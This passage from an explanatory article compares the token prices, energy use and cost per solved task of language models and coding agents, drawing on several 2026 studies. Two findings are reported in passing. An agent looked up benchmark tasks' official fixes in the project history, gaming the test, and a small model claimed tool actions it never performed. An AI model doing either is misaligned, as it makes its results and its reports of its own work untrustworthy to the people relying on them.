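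The correction hardly affects the conclusion. Subtracting the whole overshoot from the output term would still leave output accounting for 85% of the energy.

A more serious problem is that Cho and colleagues don't report the batch size or the number of tasks they ran in parallel, though they do list the maximum context length and the share of GPU memory that their server could use. Their method implies that they ran one call at a time. If calls had overlapped, each reading would have included energy used by other calls, and the equation would probably have fitted much worse.

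The size of the output coefficient suggests the same thing. On the same type of GPU, *Where Do the Joules Go?* measured 0.15 to 0.31 J per output token for full batches on Qwen 3 32B, a slightly larger model. Cho and colleagues' 3.5 J is 11 to 23 times as much. The true gap is wider, because Cho and colleagues subtracted idle power and the other study did not.

A commercial service would normally run many calls together, so it makes sense to redo the example with lower figures for output. This table keeps the coefficients for new and cached input and changes only the energy per output token:

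| Energy per output token | Energy for the run | Output's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.51 J (as measured) | 62.8 kJ | 86% |
| 1.0 J | 24.1 kJ | 64% |
| 0.56 J | 17.3 kJ | 50% |
| 0.3 J | 13.3 kJ | 35% |
| 0.2 J | 11.8 kJ | 26% |
| 0.12 J | 10.5 kJ | 18% |

At 0.2 to 0.3 J per output token, which is typical of large batches, output's share of the energy falls to between a quarter and a third. At 0.12 J per output token, it would equal output's share of the bill at K3's prices.

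Output's share of the energy on a busy server is probably higher than a third, for two reasons. First, batching should also reduce the energy for input. If it halved both input coefficients, output's share would be 42% to 52%. Second, long histories raise the energy per output token. The figures of 0.2 to 0.3 J come from chat and problem-solving requests that start with short inputs, while most of the single agent's runs reached 32,000 to 64,000 tokens of context. Niu and colleagues' 0.64 J for a much smaller model came from histories of only about 14,000 tokens, although that figure includes the energy for reading the history.

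Neither version includes the energy for fetching old text from slower storage or another machine, though a large service would have to do some of this. Cho and colleagues' cached-input coefficient leaves it out because they gave the cache enough room to hold every run in full.

### What is left of the claim about output tokens

There is good evidence that output accounts for most of a coding agent's energy use when a developer runs one agent on their own GPU. This has not been shown for a busy service, and it could well be wrong there. An output token would still use the most energy, but about 6 to 9 times as much as a new input token and 100 to 150 times as much as a cached one, instead of 103 and 1,722 times.

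Those smaller ratios are not far from the ones in the price lists, where output costs 3 to 5 times as much as new input and 50 to 200 times as much as cached input. Relative token prices are therefore a fair rough guide to relative energy use on a server with large batches, but a very poor one on a server handling one call at a time. Sellers use large batches, but the evidence that their prices follow energy use is still indirect, because it combines two studies of different models and nobody has measured all three types of token in a full batch of agents.

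The comparison between the three agent systems also changes. At 0.2 to 0.3 J per output token, BOAD would use slightly more energy than HyperAgent, and the ranking by energy would match the ranking by bill. Above about 0.32 J per output token, HyperAgent uses the most energy again. In either case, HyperAgent uses 41% fewer tokens than the single agent but far more energy (44% to 54% more with large batches, and 112% more as measured). The finding that total token counts are a bad guide to energy therefore holds up better than the finding that output accounts for nearly all of the energy.

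Batch size also affects whether an agent uses more energy reading or writing. If an agent reads a 10,000-token file and then writes a 1,000-token script, the file costs 3 cents and the script 1.5 cents at K3's prices. By the 27B model's coefficients, the file takes 340 J and the script 3,500 J when the agent has the GPU to itself. In a large batch, the script would take 200 to 300 J, slightly less than the file, if the energy for input stayed the same.

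Losing the cache just before the last call of the 42-call session would add 18% to the bill at K3's prices, because the server would have to run prefill on about 24,000 tokens again. The extra prefill would add only 3% to the session's energy if the server handled one call at a time, but about 21% if output took 0.25 J per token.

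## Why can a lower price per token lead to a more expensive task?

The cost of a task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. If model A's price per token is a quarter of model B's but model A uses five times as many tokens, the task costs 25% more on model A. Token counts differ this much mainly because some models write far more thinking tokens than others. Sellers charge for thinking tokens at the output price.

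Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, gave two closed models the same question about lottery odds from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Both models used a similar method and got the right answer:

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $3.00 | $14.00 |
| Thinking tokens | 11,749 | 461 |
| Tokens in the answer | 586 | 562 |
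| Cost of the output | 3.7 cents | 1.4 cents |

GPT-5.2 charges almost five times as much per output token, but its answer cost less than half as much.

### How often prices and bills disagree

Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine sets of questions, 11,872 questions in all. The sets cover mathematics, science, programming, visual puzzles, factual knowledge and open-ended chat. Each question was a single call without caching, so its cost was just new input and output (including thinking) at their list prices. To rank the models by price, they added each model's input and output prices and called the sum its listed price. Totals from the March 2026 version of the paper are:

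| Model | Listed price | Total cost | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 (open-weight) | $1.50 | $23 | 17.2M |
| GPT-5 Mini | $2.25 | $53 | 23.2M |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 | 208.7M |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | $3.60 | $290 | 91.6M |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $37 | 0.02M |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 | 91.9M |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 | 34.1M |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 | 24.2M |

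The March version covers eight models, which make 28 pairs, and nine question sets, for a total of 252 comparisons. The model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of them, or 21.8%. This happened in 3 of the 28 pairs on open-ended chat, the lowest count, and in 9 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the highest.

The researchers tested whether thinking tokens were responsible by recalculating every bill as if thinking tokens were free. They compared the price and cost rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 when two rankings match exactly. When thinking tokens were included in the bill, an average of 6.1 of the 28 pairs were reversed on each question set, giving a τ of 0.563. When they were free, an average of 1.8 pairs were reversed and τ rose to 0.873.

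This is good evidence that thinking causes most of the reversals in these tests. However, the researchers changed only the bills, not the models' behaviour. A model with thinking turned off would write different answers, so the test can't show what users would pay for them.

### How much depends on the study's design

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one of the eight models that ran with its thinking mode off. By a count from the paper's table of costs, Haiku is in 25 of the 55 reversals, and excluding it lowers the reversal rate to 30 in 189, or 15.9%. Haiku is also in the paper's largest reversal, a factor of 28, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost $219 on MMLU-Pro and Haiku cost $7.84. Among the models with thinking on, the largest reversal is a factor of 8.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $367 on a set of short factual questions, while Opus 4.6, which has about twice the listed price, cost $41.

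Another 16 reversals are between models with almost the same listed price. Gemini 3.1 Pro ($14.00) cost more than GPT-5.2 ($15.75) on all nine sets, and Gemini 3 Flash ($3.50) cost more than Kimi K2.5 ($3.60) on seven. A buyer would hardly expect such close prices to predict which bill is lower. That leaves 14 reversals in the other 171 comparisons, and in 12 of them the model with the lower price is one of Google's two models. Large surprises are therefore less common than a reader might assume from the 21.8% reversal rate, and many come from a few models that generate unusually many thinking tokens.

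Adding the input and output prices gives them equal weight. This hardly matters for these questions, because ranking the models by output price alone gives the same order, apart from a tie between Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. It would matter for agents. Output makes up $15 of Kimi K3's $18 combined list price, but it was less than a fifth of the bill in the real agent sessions described earlier, where most of the input came from the cache at a discount.

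Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, raises two further problems with Chen and colleagues' study. They ran each model at a single reasoning setting, so a difference between two models could come from the settings. They also analysed cost separately from quality, so a wrong answer counts the same as a right one, and a model that gives up early would look cheap.

In the May 2026 revision, Chen and colleagues found reversals in 32% of comparisons over 12 sets of tasks, including work by agents. Agents add a second source of variation, because one model may take ten times as many turns as another to do the same job. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash's listed price is 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher. The March version used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4, so the rise in reversals from 21.8% to 32% may reflect the change of models as well as the new tasks.

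### What happens when the reasoning effort changes

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, high and max, which controls how much they think. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied this setting on eight models while keeping the tasks and instructions the same. Four of the models are open-weight: Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Several of the researchers work at Together AI, a company that sells access to open-weight models.

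One comparison separated the cost of effort from its benefits by including only the tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. Extra effort brought no benefit on those tasks, but the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at extra high. Input accounts for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase, because the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 and each call sent the history again. Higher effort therefore makes an agent more expensive even without counting the thinking tokens.

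Turning thinking off doesn't reliably save money either. With thinking off, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, averaged 21.5 calls to solve the same tasks it solved in 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much.

Effort also changes how many tasks a model solves. For Kimi K3, the success rates were:

| | Low | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (30 mathematics problems) | 65.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
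| GPQA Diamond (198 science questions) | 84.2% | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected (44 software tasks) | 54.5% | 52.3% | 70.5% |

Each increase in effort improved results on the single-call questions. The agent results are less clear because Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting. K3's drop from 80.9% to 73.0% on Terminal-Bench could easily be due to chance. The software tasks are labelled "corrected" because the original version let agents find the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, so some of the apparent benefit of effort in that version came from looking up the answer.

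The researchers also tested a policy that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check finds the result wrong. Compared with always using max effort on Terminal-Bench, it raised K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same policy cost 88% more than always using max. The retries can't have cost more than running every task at max, so the low-effort attempts must have cost at least 88% as much as max-effort ones.

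Moon tested a smaller change, asking for high effort explicitly instead of leaving the setting out. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Sonnet 5 uses high effort by default, so the two should have the same effect. Moon sent 30 AIME problems five times each way. The calls that asked for high effort cost an average of 8.0 cents, and the others cost 7.0 cents. Their accuracy was 92.7% and 91.3% respectively, too close to tell apart. The calls that asked for high effort always went first in the queue, which may have contributed to the cost difference. Still, the 15% gap is a reason to report the exact request as well as the model's name when comparing costs.

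### Do open-weight models use more tokens?

*Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* (Nous Research, 2025) found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. Nous Research tested the models on a small set of trivial knowledge questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles, running each model five times on each item. On average, the open-weight models used about three times as many tokens on the knowledge questions and less than twice as many on mathematics and logic. On one problem about apple trees, DeepSeek R1 averaged 3,104 thinking tokens and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268.

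Gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, yet it used fewer tokens than any other model on the knowledge questions. Nvidia's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super also used fewer tokens than most closed models on mathematics. The pattern in 2025 therefore probably reflected how particular developers trained their models.

By early 2026, the division between open and closed models was weaker still. In the March data from Chen and colleagues, Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash used the most thinking tokens. MiniMax M2.5 used fewer than any closed model with thinking turned on, and it was the cheapest of all eight models on eight of the nine question sets. Kimi K2.5 used about 2.7 times as many thinking tokens as GPT-5.2, but it cost more than a thinking model with a higher listed price in only 1 of 27 comparisons ($44 against $35 for GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro). Its total bill was 55% of GPT-5.2's, although its listed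 price is only 23% of GPT-5.2's.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that benchmarks AI models, publishes the average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, a mix of tests. At Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 the figures were:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 44 | $0.04 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 51 | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 57 | $0.94 |
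| GPT-5.6 Sol | higher than K3 | $1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | similar to K3 | $1.80 |

K3 cost about half as much as a closed model of similar ability, but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher. Costs vary far more among the open-weight models than between K3 and its closed rivals. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, which also uses Artificial Analysis's data, reports $2.75 per task for Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 and $0.47 for GLM-5.2 at its maximum effort.

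In April 2026, Artificial Analysis found that the open-weight models Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro were comparable to leading closed models at between a sixth and half of the price. A chart from the company, described by the software developer Simon Willison, shows DeepSeek V4 Flash scoring 50 at about 2.8 cents per task. Models of similar or lower ability, including Kimi K3 at low effort, cost ten times as much.

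All these figures predate the current version of the index, which uses different tests. On that version, Artificial Analysis gives K3.1 Pro a score of 46 and K3 at low effort a score of 17. According to its Kimi K3 page, the low setting used 32 million output tokens to complete the tests, against a median of 107 million for open-weight models of similar size. But it also scored below the median of 23, so a low token count alone doesn't show that a model is efficient. K3.1 Pro's list prices are a third lower than K3's, so it would have cost about $0.63 per task in July if it had used the same number of tokens as K3. However, a newer model may use a quite different number.

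K3's token use relative to its predecessor, K2.6, varies widely between tests. On the July index, K3 used 132 million output tokens, 21% fewer than K2.6. But on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, Artificial Analysis found that K3 averaged 120,000 output tokens and 83 turns per task, while K2.6 averaged 42,000 tokens and 54 turns. K3's output price is $15 per million tokens, and K2.6's was $4. The output for a Briefcase task therefore cost about $1.80 with K3 and 17 cents with K2.6, a ratio of nearly 11, compared with only about 3 on the index.

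The type of task can even reverse the order of two open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, a small fraction of K3's prices. Sun and colleagues give approximate totals for what they spent on each model. Dividing those by the number of attempts gives:

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| One AIME attempt | $0.0025 | $0.14 |
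| One Terminal-Bench task | $1.43 | $0.81 |

V4 Flash was 57 times cheaper than K3 for a mathematics problem but 1.8 times more expensive for a command-line task. The command-line task cost $1.43 with V4 Flash, enough to buy about ten million input tokens, so the agent's sessions were probably very long. The comparison is rough because the researchers used four effort settings for V4 Flash and three for K3. They also multiplied the usual time limit by nine for V4 Flash and by five for K3, which gave a stuck agent more time to add to the cost.

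### The same task, run again

A single run doesn't reliably show what a task costs. Chen and colleagues ran each of 60 AIME problems six times on three closed models. On average, the run with the most thinking tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest. The largest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini, while the ratio for Gemini 3 Flash never exceeded about 2.

The typical spread around a question's average cost, measured by the standard deviation, was 29%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no method could accurately predict the cost of a single question. This matters less over many questions, because the differences average out. With 1,000 independent questions of similar cost, a 29% spread on each makes the total uncertain by about 1%.

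Bai and colleagues ran each model as a coding agent four times on each problem and found that runs on the same task could differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next one and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly.

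Some models also consistently used more tokens than others. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, which suggests that the heavier users weren't just attempting harder problems. On those problems, GPT-5 looked at and edited fewer files, while about half of Kimi K2's file actions repeated an earlier one.

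The gap in token use grew when agents failed. Compared with the problems that every model solved, the 100 problems that no model solved took GPT-5 less than half a million more tokens, but took Kimi K2 about two million more. Kimi K2 also had the lowest accuracy of the eight models, so it used these extra tokens more often.

Neither people nor models predicted token use well. Human experts' ratings of how long a problem would take correlated only weakly with token use (τ = 0.32). The agents' advance estimates of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use, and every model underestimated its use overall.

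### Different tokenizers

Even if two models wrote the same text, their sellers could bill for different numbers of tokens, because each model has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the character sequences that appear most often in a sample of text, so the number of tokens depends on the sample and the size of the vocabulary. A tokenizer built mainly from English prose tends to split other languages and computer code into more tokens.

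Nous Research compared the number of characters models wrote with the number of tokens billed. Open-weight models averaged between 3 and 3.4 characters per token. A text of 10,000 characters is 3,333 tokens at 3 characters per token and 2,941 tokens at 3.4. At the same price per token, the text would cost 13% more for the model that averages 3 characters per token.

Some of that range may come from the text itself, because each model wrote its own answers. The range is also small compared with the differences in how many thinking tokens the models use. Kimi K2.5 used more than five times as many as MiniMax M2.5 on the same questions, so tokenizers can change which model costs more only when the two bills are already close.

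Customers of closed models usually can't check the number of tokens they are billed for. Nous Research found that OpenAI's and some of Anthropic's models returned only about 0.3 characters per billed token, because the companies showed a summary of the thinking instead of the full text. Anyone running an open-weight model can read and count every token.

### Cost per solved task

A cheap attempt is no bargain if the model fails and someone has to try again. Cost per solved task works like energy per solved task: it is the average cost per attempt divided by the share of tasks solved. If *s* is that share, this is the same as:

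Cost per solved task = cost of a successful attempt + ((1 − *s*) / *s*) × cost of a failed attempt

Suppose model A spends $0.40 when it succeeds and $1.00 when it fails, and it solves half its tasks. Model B spends $0.90 either way and solves 90%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per attempt | $0.70 | $0.90 |
| Failed attempts per solved task | 1 | 0.11 |
| Cost of those failures | $1.00 | $0.10 |
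| Cost per solved task | $1.40 | $1.00 |

Model A is 22% cheaper per attempt and 40% more expensive per solved task.

When nearly every attempt succeeds, failures hardly change the cost comparison between models. On Moon's 30 AIME problems, GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized model, averaged 2.3 cents per call and solved 28, for 2.5 cents per correct answer. Claude Fable 5 averaged 21.6 cents per call and solved all 30, so it also cost 21.6 cents per correct answer. Using Fable 5 for all 30 problems cost about $5.78 more, or $2.89 for each of the two extra correct answers.

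Failures matter more in long agent tasks. Sun and colleagues reanalysed published runs of DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, and calculated what would happen if an agent made one attempt and then one retry if it failed. GLM-5.2 is the only open-weight model in the analysis. Dividing their average cost per task by their success rates gives the last column:

| Model | Effort on first try, then on retry | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
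|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | low, low | 2.8% | $0.03 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | extra high, extra high | 70.6% | $0.43 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | low, low | 59.6% | $1.69 | $2.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | extra high, extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 | $7.56 |
| GLM-5.2 | high, high | 52.7% | $4.78 | $9.07 |
| GLM-5.2 | max, max | 61.5% | $6.14 | $9.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, low | 43.8% | $3.81 | $8.69 |
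| Claude Sonnet 5 | extra high, extra high | 64.2% | $17.61 | $27.43 |

Luna at low effort was by far the cheapest per task, but it failed so often that each solved task cost 1.7 times as much as at extra high effort. For Sol and Sonnet 5, low effort cost less per solved task but left more tasks unsolved. Reports of cost per solved task should therefore include the success rate, because a model that solves only easy problems can have a low cost per solved task.

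GLM-5.2 cost a third as much per task as Sol on the July index. But on these longer tasks, Sol at low effort solved about as many as GLM-5.2 at max effort and cost less than a third as much per solved task. An open-weight model that is cheaper on short tests can therefore cost more on long ones.

Someone also has to check whether an attempt succeeded, and this can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues value a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, so five minutes of checking costs about $2.80. If a person checks every attempt, model A's cost per solved task rises to ($0.70 + $2.80) / 0.5 = $7.00 and model B's to ($0.90 + $2.80) / 0.9 = $4.11. Model A would cost $5.60 per solved task even if its tokens were free.

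## Does using fewer tokens per task save energy?

If a model writes fewer output tokens and still solves as many tasks, energy use usually falls by a similar proportion. Removing input tokens saves much less, and it can raise energy use if the agent then has to repeat work or the server can no longer reuse its cache. Token counts are a poor guide to differences in energy use between models.

### Energy per task and energy per solved task

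Energy per task is the energy used by all the model calls in a task, and energy per solved task is that figure divided by the share of tasks solved. Ideally, both also include the energy the machine uses while it runs tools.

*Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* splits the second measure into three factors:

Energy per solved task = (model-call energy / output tokens) × (output tokens / solved tasks) × (whole-task energy / model-call energy)

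The last factor adds the energy of running tools and waiting. Using fewer tokens per solved task saves energy only if the other two factors don't rise enough to cancel the reduction.

Finishing a task is also different from solving it. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, ran four open-weight models on conversations that each needed several tool calls:

| Model | Conversations finished | Conversations solved | Energy per conversation | Energy per solved conversation |
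|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 96% | 86% | 983 J | 1,145 J |
| Granite 8B | 100% | 0% | 1,860 J | undefined |
| gpt-oss 20B | 96% | 78% | 2,223 J | 2,834 J |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100% | 76% | 3,458 J | 4,546 J |

Granite used the second-least energy per conversation, but it didn't solve the task in any of them. In the six conversations the researchers checked by hand, it wrote its tool calls as text or reported actions it never took.

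Energy per task also depends on which equipment researchers count. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured 2,989 kJ per task for Qwen3.8-27B on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Cho and colleagues measured 57 kJ for a single agent using Qwen3.6-27B on the same benchmark, so Luo's figure is about 52 times as high. By division, Luo's agent wrote about 3.3 times as many output tokens and used about 16 times as much energy per token.

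Much of the gap in energy per token comes from how the two studies measure it. Luo and colleagues count the whole server, including idle power and the time spent running tools, and the GPUs account for 56% of that energy. Cho and colleagues count only the GPU, only during model calls, and subtract idle power. The studies also use different GPUs and number formats. Comparisons of energy per task are therefore most reliable within a single study.

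### When efficiency improves but the task uses more energy

Efficiency claims are usually based on fewer tokens, more tokens per joule, or more tokens per second per watt. The example below shows how the first two can improve while energy per task rises. It uses Cho and colleagues' figures for the 27B model, rounded to 0.034 J per new input token, 0.002 J per cached token and 3.5 J per output token.

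| | Original agent | Shorter history | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Cached input | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Output | 15,000 | 18,000 | 30,000 |
| Total tokens | 2,115,000 | 1,218,000 | 2,130,000 |
| Energy per task | 59.9 kJ | 71.8 kJ | 112.4 kJ |
| Output tokens per kilojoule | 250 | 251 | 267 |

The agent with the shorter history uses 42% fewer tokens but 20% more energy, because the server runs prefill on more text and the agent writes 3,000 more tokens. The agent with longer replies produces 7% more output tokens per joule because it spreads the input energy over more output, but it uses nearly twice as much energy per task.

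Tokens per second per watt equals tokens per joule when the watts are measured power draw, since a watt is one joule per second. The two can differ when the watts are a chip's rating or the power a facility sets aside. Suppose a GPU rated at 700 W produces 100 tokens per second while drawing 300 W, and a new setting raises its output to 120 tokens per second and its draw to 400 W. Tokens per second per rated watt rise by 20%, but each token takes 3.3 J instead of 3.0 J, so the same task uses 11% more energy.

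In the quantization study, an agent had to summarise a database of sales. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B used 14% less energy per output token than the 8-bit version, but 29% more energy per solved task. It needed an average of 430 output tokens instead of 271 (59% more). In six of its ten attempts, it submitted a correct answer with a closing brace missing and had to submit it again. Both versions solved the task every time. The 29% comes from multiplying the three factors: 0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 = 1.29.

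A 14% saving in energy per token is cancelled out if a task takes about 16% more tokens (1 / 0.86 = 1.16). On almost all of the 29 tasks, 4-bit used less energy per token. In each of the study's three main tests, though, three tasks used clearly more energy per solved task at 4-bit, with a median increase of 66% and a maximum of 3.5 times. Most tasks did not show this increase, and the 4-bit average ranged from 17% more energy to 8% less, so 4-bit is often still a reasonable choice.

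### Dropping old tool results

An agent's history is mostly old tool results, such as files it has read, so deleting them might save tokens. Cho and colleagues tested a method that keeps the five most recent tool results and replaces each older one with a short placeholder. They applied it to HyperAgent and BOAD, the two multi-agent systems described earlier, on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

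Energy rose and the pass rate fell in all four combinations of system and model. The last column multiplies the change in output tokens by Cho and colleagues' energy per output token:

| System and model | Pass rate | Output tokens | GPU energy per task | Change in energy | Part due to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent, 35B-A3B | 66.0% → 56.8% | 48,500 → 53,300 | 25.6 → 34.8 kJ | +9.2 kJ | +3.2 kJ |
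| BOAD, 35B-A3B | 69.8% → 63.2% | 28,500 → 33,500 | 17.5 → 26.9 kJ | +9.4 kJ | +3.3 kJ |
| HyperAgent, 27B | 69.8% → 64.8% | 35,400 → 34,000 | 121.8 → 135.8 kJ | +14.0 kJ | −4.9 kJ |
| BOAD, 27B | 71.8% → 70.2% | 24,300 → 26,200 | 89.0 → 122.9 kJ | +34.0 kJ | +6.7 kJ |

Cho and colleagues attribute the increase in energy use to agents losing text they still needed, then searching for it again and writing more output. This is probably part of the explanation, but the extra output accounts for at most about a third of the increase. With HyperAgent on the 27B model, energy use rose even though output fell.

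The rest probably comes from the cache. Each time a new tool result arrives, the method replaces the sixth most recent one with a placeholder. On nearly every call, this breaks the cache for all the text after the placeholder. On the 35B model, a new input token uses about 12 times as much energy as a cached one.

This would explain the size of the increase. For BOAD on the 35B model, 6.1 kJ of the increase doesn't come from output, and processing about 950,000 extra new input tokens would use that much energy. The three systems in the study averaged about 130 calls per task on this model, so that is roughly 7,000 tokens per call, a plausible length for five tool results and the replies between them. All the cached input in an average BOAD run uses about 2 kJ, so deleting every cached token would have saved only 11% of the energy.

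The method did save energy in some cases, cutting HyperAgent's use with the 27B model from 360 to 229 kJ on the 22 tasks with the longest histories. On the same tasks, BOAD's energy use rose from 210 to 238 kJ. Shortening a very long history once, rather than a little on every call, would break the cache only once. Neuralwatt's *Reviewing K3, DSv4F, and GLM5.2 Models for Real-world Energy Impact* describes a similar approach, an agent plugin that condenses the conversation when the agent goes idle, before the server discards the cache.

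### Writing less

In Cho and colleagues' tests, the changes that saved energy were the ones that reduced output. One was "caveman prompting", an instruction to answer in simpler, terser language, which doesn't change the model's thinking. It cut energy use by 15% to 35% but lowered the pass rate by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in three of the four combinations.

The other was a search agent called the Librarian, which replaces the agent that looks up code. It works differently in four ways:

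- It keeps one session for the whole task, so it remembers earlier searches.
- It answers with file names and line numbers, and a program fetches the text, so the model doesn't have to write the code out again.
- It only looks things up and leaves analysis to other agents.
- Before each search, it receives a list of the lines that other agents have edited since its last one.

The Librarian cut energy by 11% to 25% on SWE-bench Verified, and the pass rate stayed the same or rose slightly. On 100 newer tasks from SWE-Bench-Live, it cut energy by about 30%, while HyperAgent solved two fewer tasks and BOAD solved two more. In a test that removed one feature at a time, the session memory made the smallest difference. Answering with line numbers mattered most for HyperAgent, and sticking to lookups mattered most for BOAD.

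Dividing the energy by the pass rate gives energy per solved task for BOAD:

| BOAD set-up | 35B-A3B: pass rate | 35B-A3B: energy per solved task | 27B: pass rate | 27B: energy per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69.8% | 25.0 kJ | 71.8% | 123.9 kJ |
| Old tool results dropped | 63.2% | 42.5 kJ | 70.2% | 175.1 kJ |
| Terse prompting | 68.4% | 21.6 kJ | 70.2% | 94.3 kJ |
| Librarian | 71.6% | 20.5 kJ | 71.8% | 99.9 kJ |
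| Terse prompting and Librarian | 70.4% | 17.6 kJ | 71.4% | 71.7 kJ |

With both changes, output fell by 28% on the 35B model and 44% on the 27B model, while energy per task fell by 29% and 42%. The close match is good evidence that output drives energy use in these runs. The savings would probably be smaller on a busy server, where each output token uses much less energy. Cho and colleagues tested only models with about 3 to 27 billion active parameters, so the results may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3.

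### Shortening the prompt

Prompt compression removes words from the input before the model sees it. *Compression Method Matters* (2026) reports 600 trials with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a gaming GPU. The strongest compression cut total tokens by 17.4% but energy by only 4.8%. Energy per token rose by 15.6%, so measuring only energy per token would make the compression look harmful even though it saved energy overall.

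The paper's main experiment used closed models, so it had to estimate their energy from token counts, assuming that an output token uses three times as much energy as an input token. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) similarly assumes that decode uses three to five times as much energy per token as prefill. Cho and colleagues measured ratios of 32 to 103 for new input.

Whether compression looks worthwhile depends on the assumed ratio of output to input energy per token. At 3 to 1, removing 1,000 input tokens saves the energy of 333 output tokens. By Cho and colleagues' figures for the 27B model, it saves the energy of only about 10, so a shorter prompt that makes the model write 11 more tokens uses more energy overall. In a large batch, with output at 0.25 J per token and the same input energy, the break-even point would be about 136 output tokens. Estimates that assume a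 ratio of 3 therefore probably overstate how much energy compression saves.

*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, lists larger savings from changing prompts and output formats. One study found that energy-conscious prompts cut energy by 20% to 45% at the same accuracy. Another found that a compact output format cut tokens by 15% to 49% and decode emissions by 77% to 88%. Fewer tokens alone can't explain that drop in emissions, because emissions per token would also have to fall by more than half. These savings are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured energy.

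### Taking fewer steps

An agent normally uses more tokens than a single model call. Panigrahy and colleagues compared the two on questions that a single call could answer. On one typical school mathematics problem, the single call wrote 130 tokens and used 142 J, while the agent wrote 778 tokens and used 853 J. Energy per token was almost the same (1.09 and 1.10 J), and both answers were correct.

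Wherever the agent and the single call each succeeded at least ten times, the agent used 1.8 to 51 times as much energy per solved task. The result reversed on an exact calculation that models usually got wrong without a calculator. With Qwen3 30B, the agent used 43% more energy per attempt but solved the problem every time, while the single call never did. Extra tokens can therefore reduce energy per solved task if they turn enough failures into successes.

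The researchers also note that an agent using *R* times as much energy per attempt as a single call uses less energy per solved task only if its success rate is more than *R* times as high. An agent that uses ten times the energy per attempt can't save energy if the single call already succeeds more than 10% of the time, because the agent would have to succeed more than 100% of the time.

*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in software engineering. Across 15 combinations of task and hardware, the set-up without an agent used the least energy in 11, and the multi-agent set-up never did. Multiple agents had the best average score at finding security flaws but used much more energy than a single agent.

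Avoiding failed attempts also saves energy. When Panigrahy and colleagues forced an agent to time out on reasoning questions, each failure added about as much energy as a complete successful run. Energy per model call barely changed, so a report of energy per call would not have shown the waste.

*AgentStop* (2026) tries to end failing runs early. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, which tend to be lower in runs that will fail. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on research questions, stopping at the fifth step cut the energy spent on failed runs by more than 20% and reduced task success by less than 5%. If failed runs account for half of an agent's energy, cutting that half by 20% and losing 5% of the successes would lower energy per solved task by about 5%. With a much smaller model, the predictions of failure were no better than chance. Stopping too early can also waste the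 energy already spent on runs that would have succeeded.

### Choosing a different model

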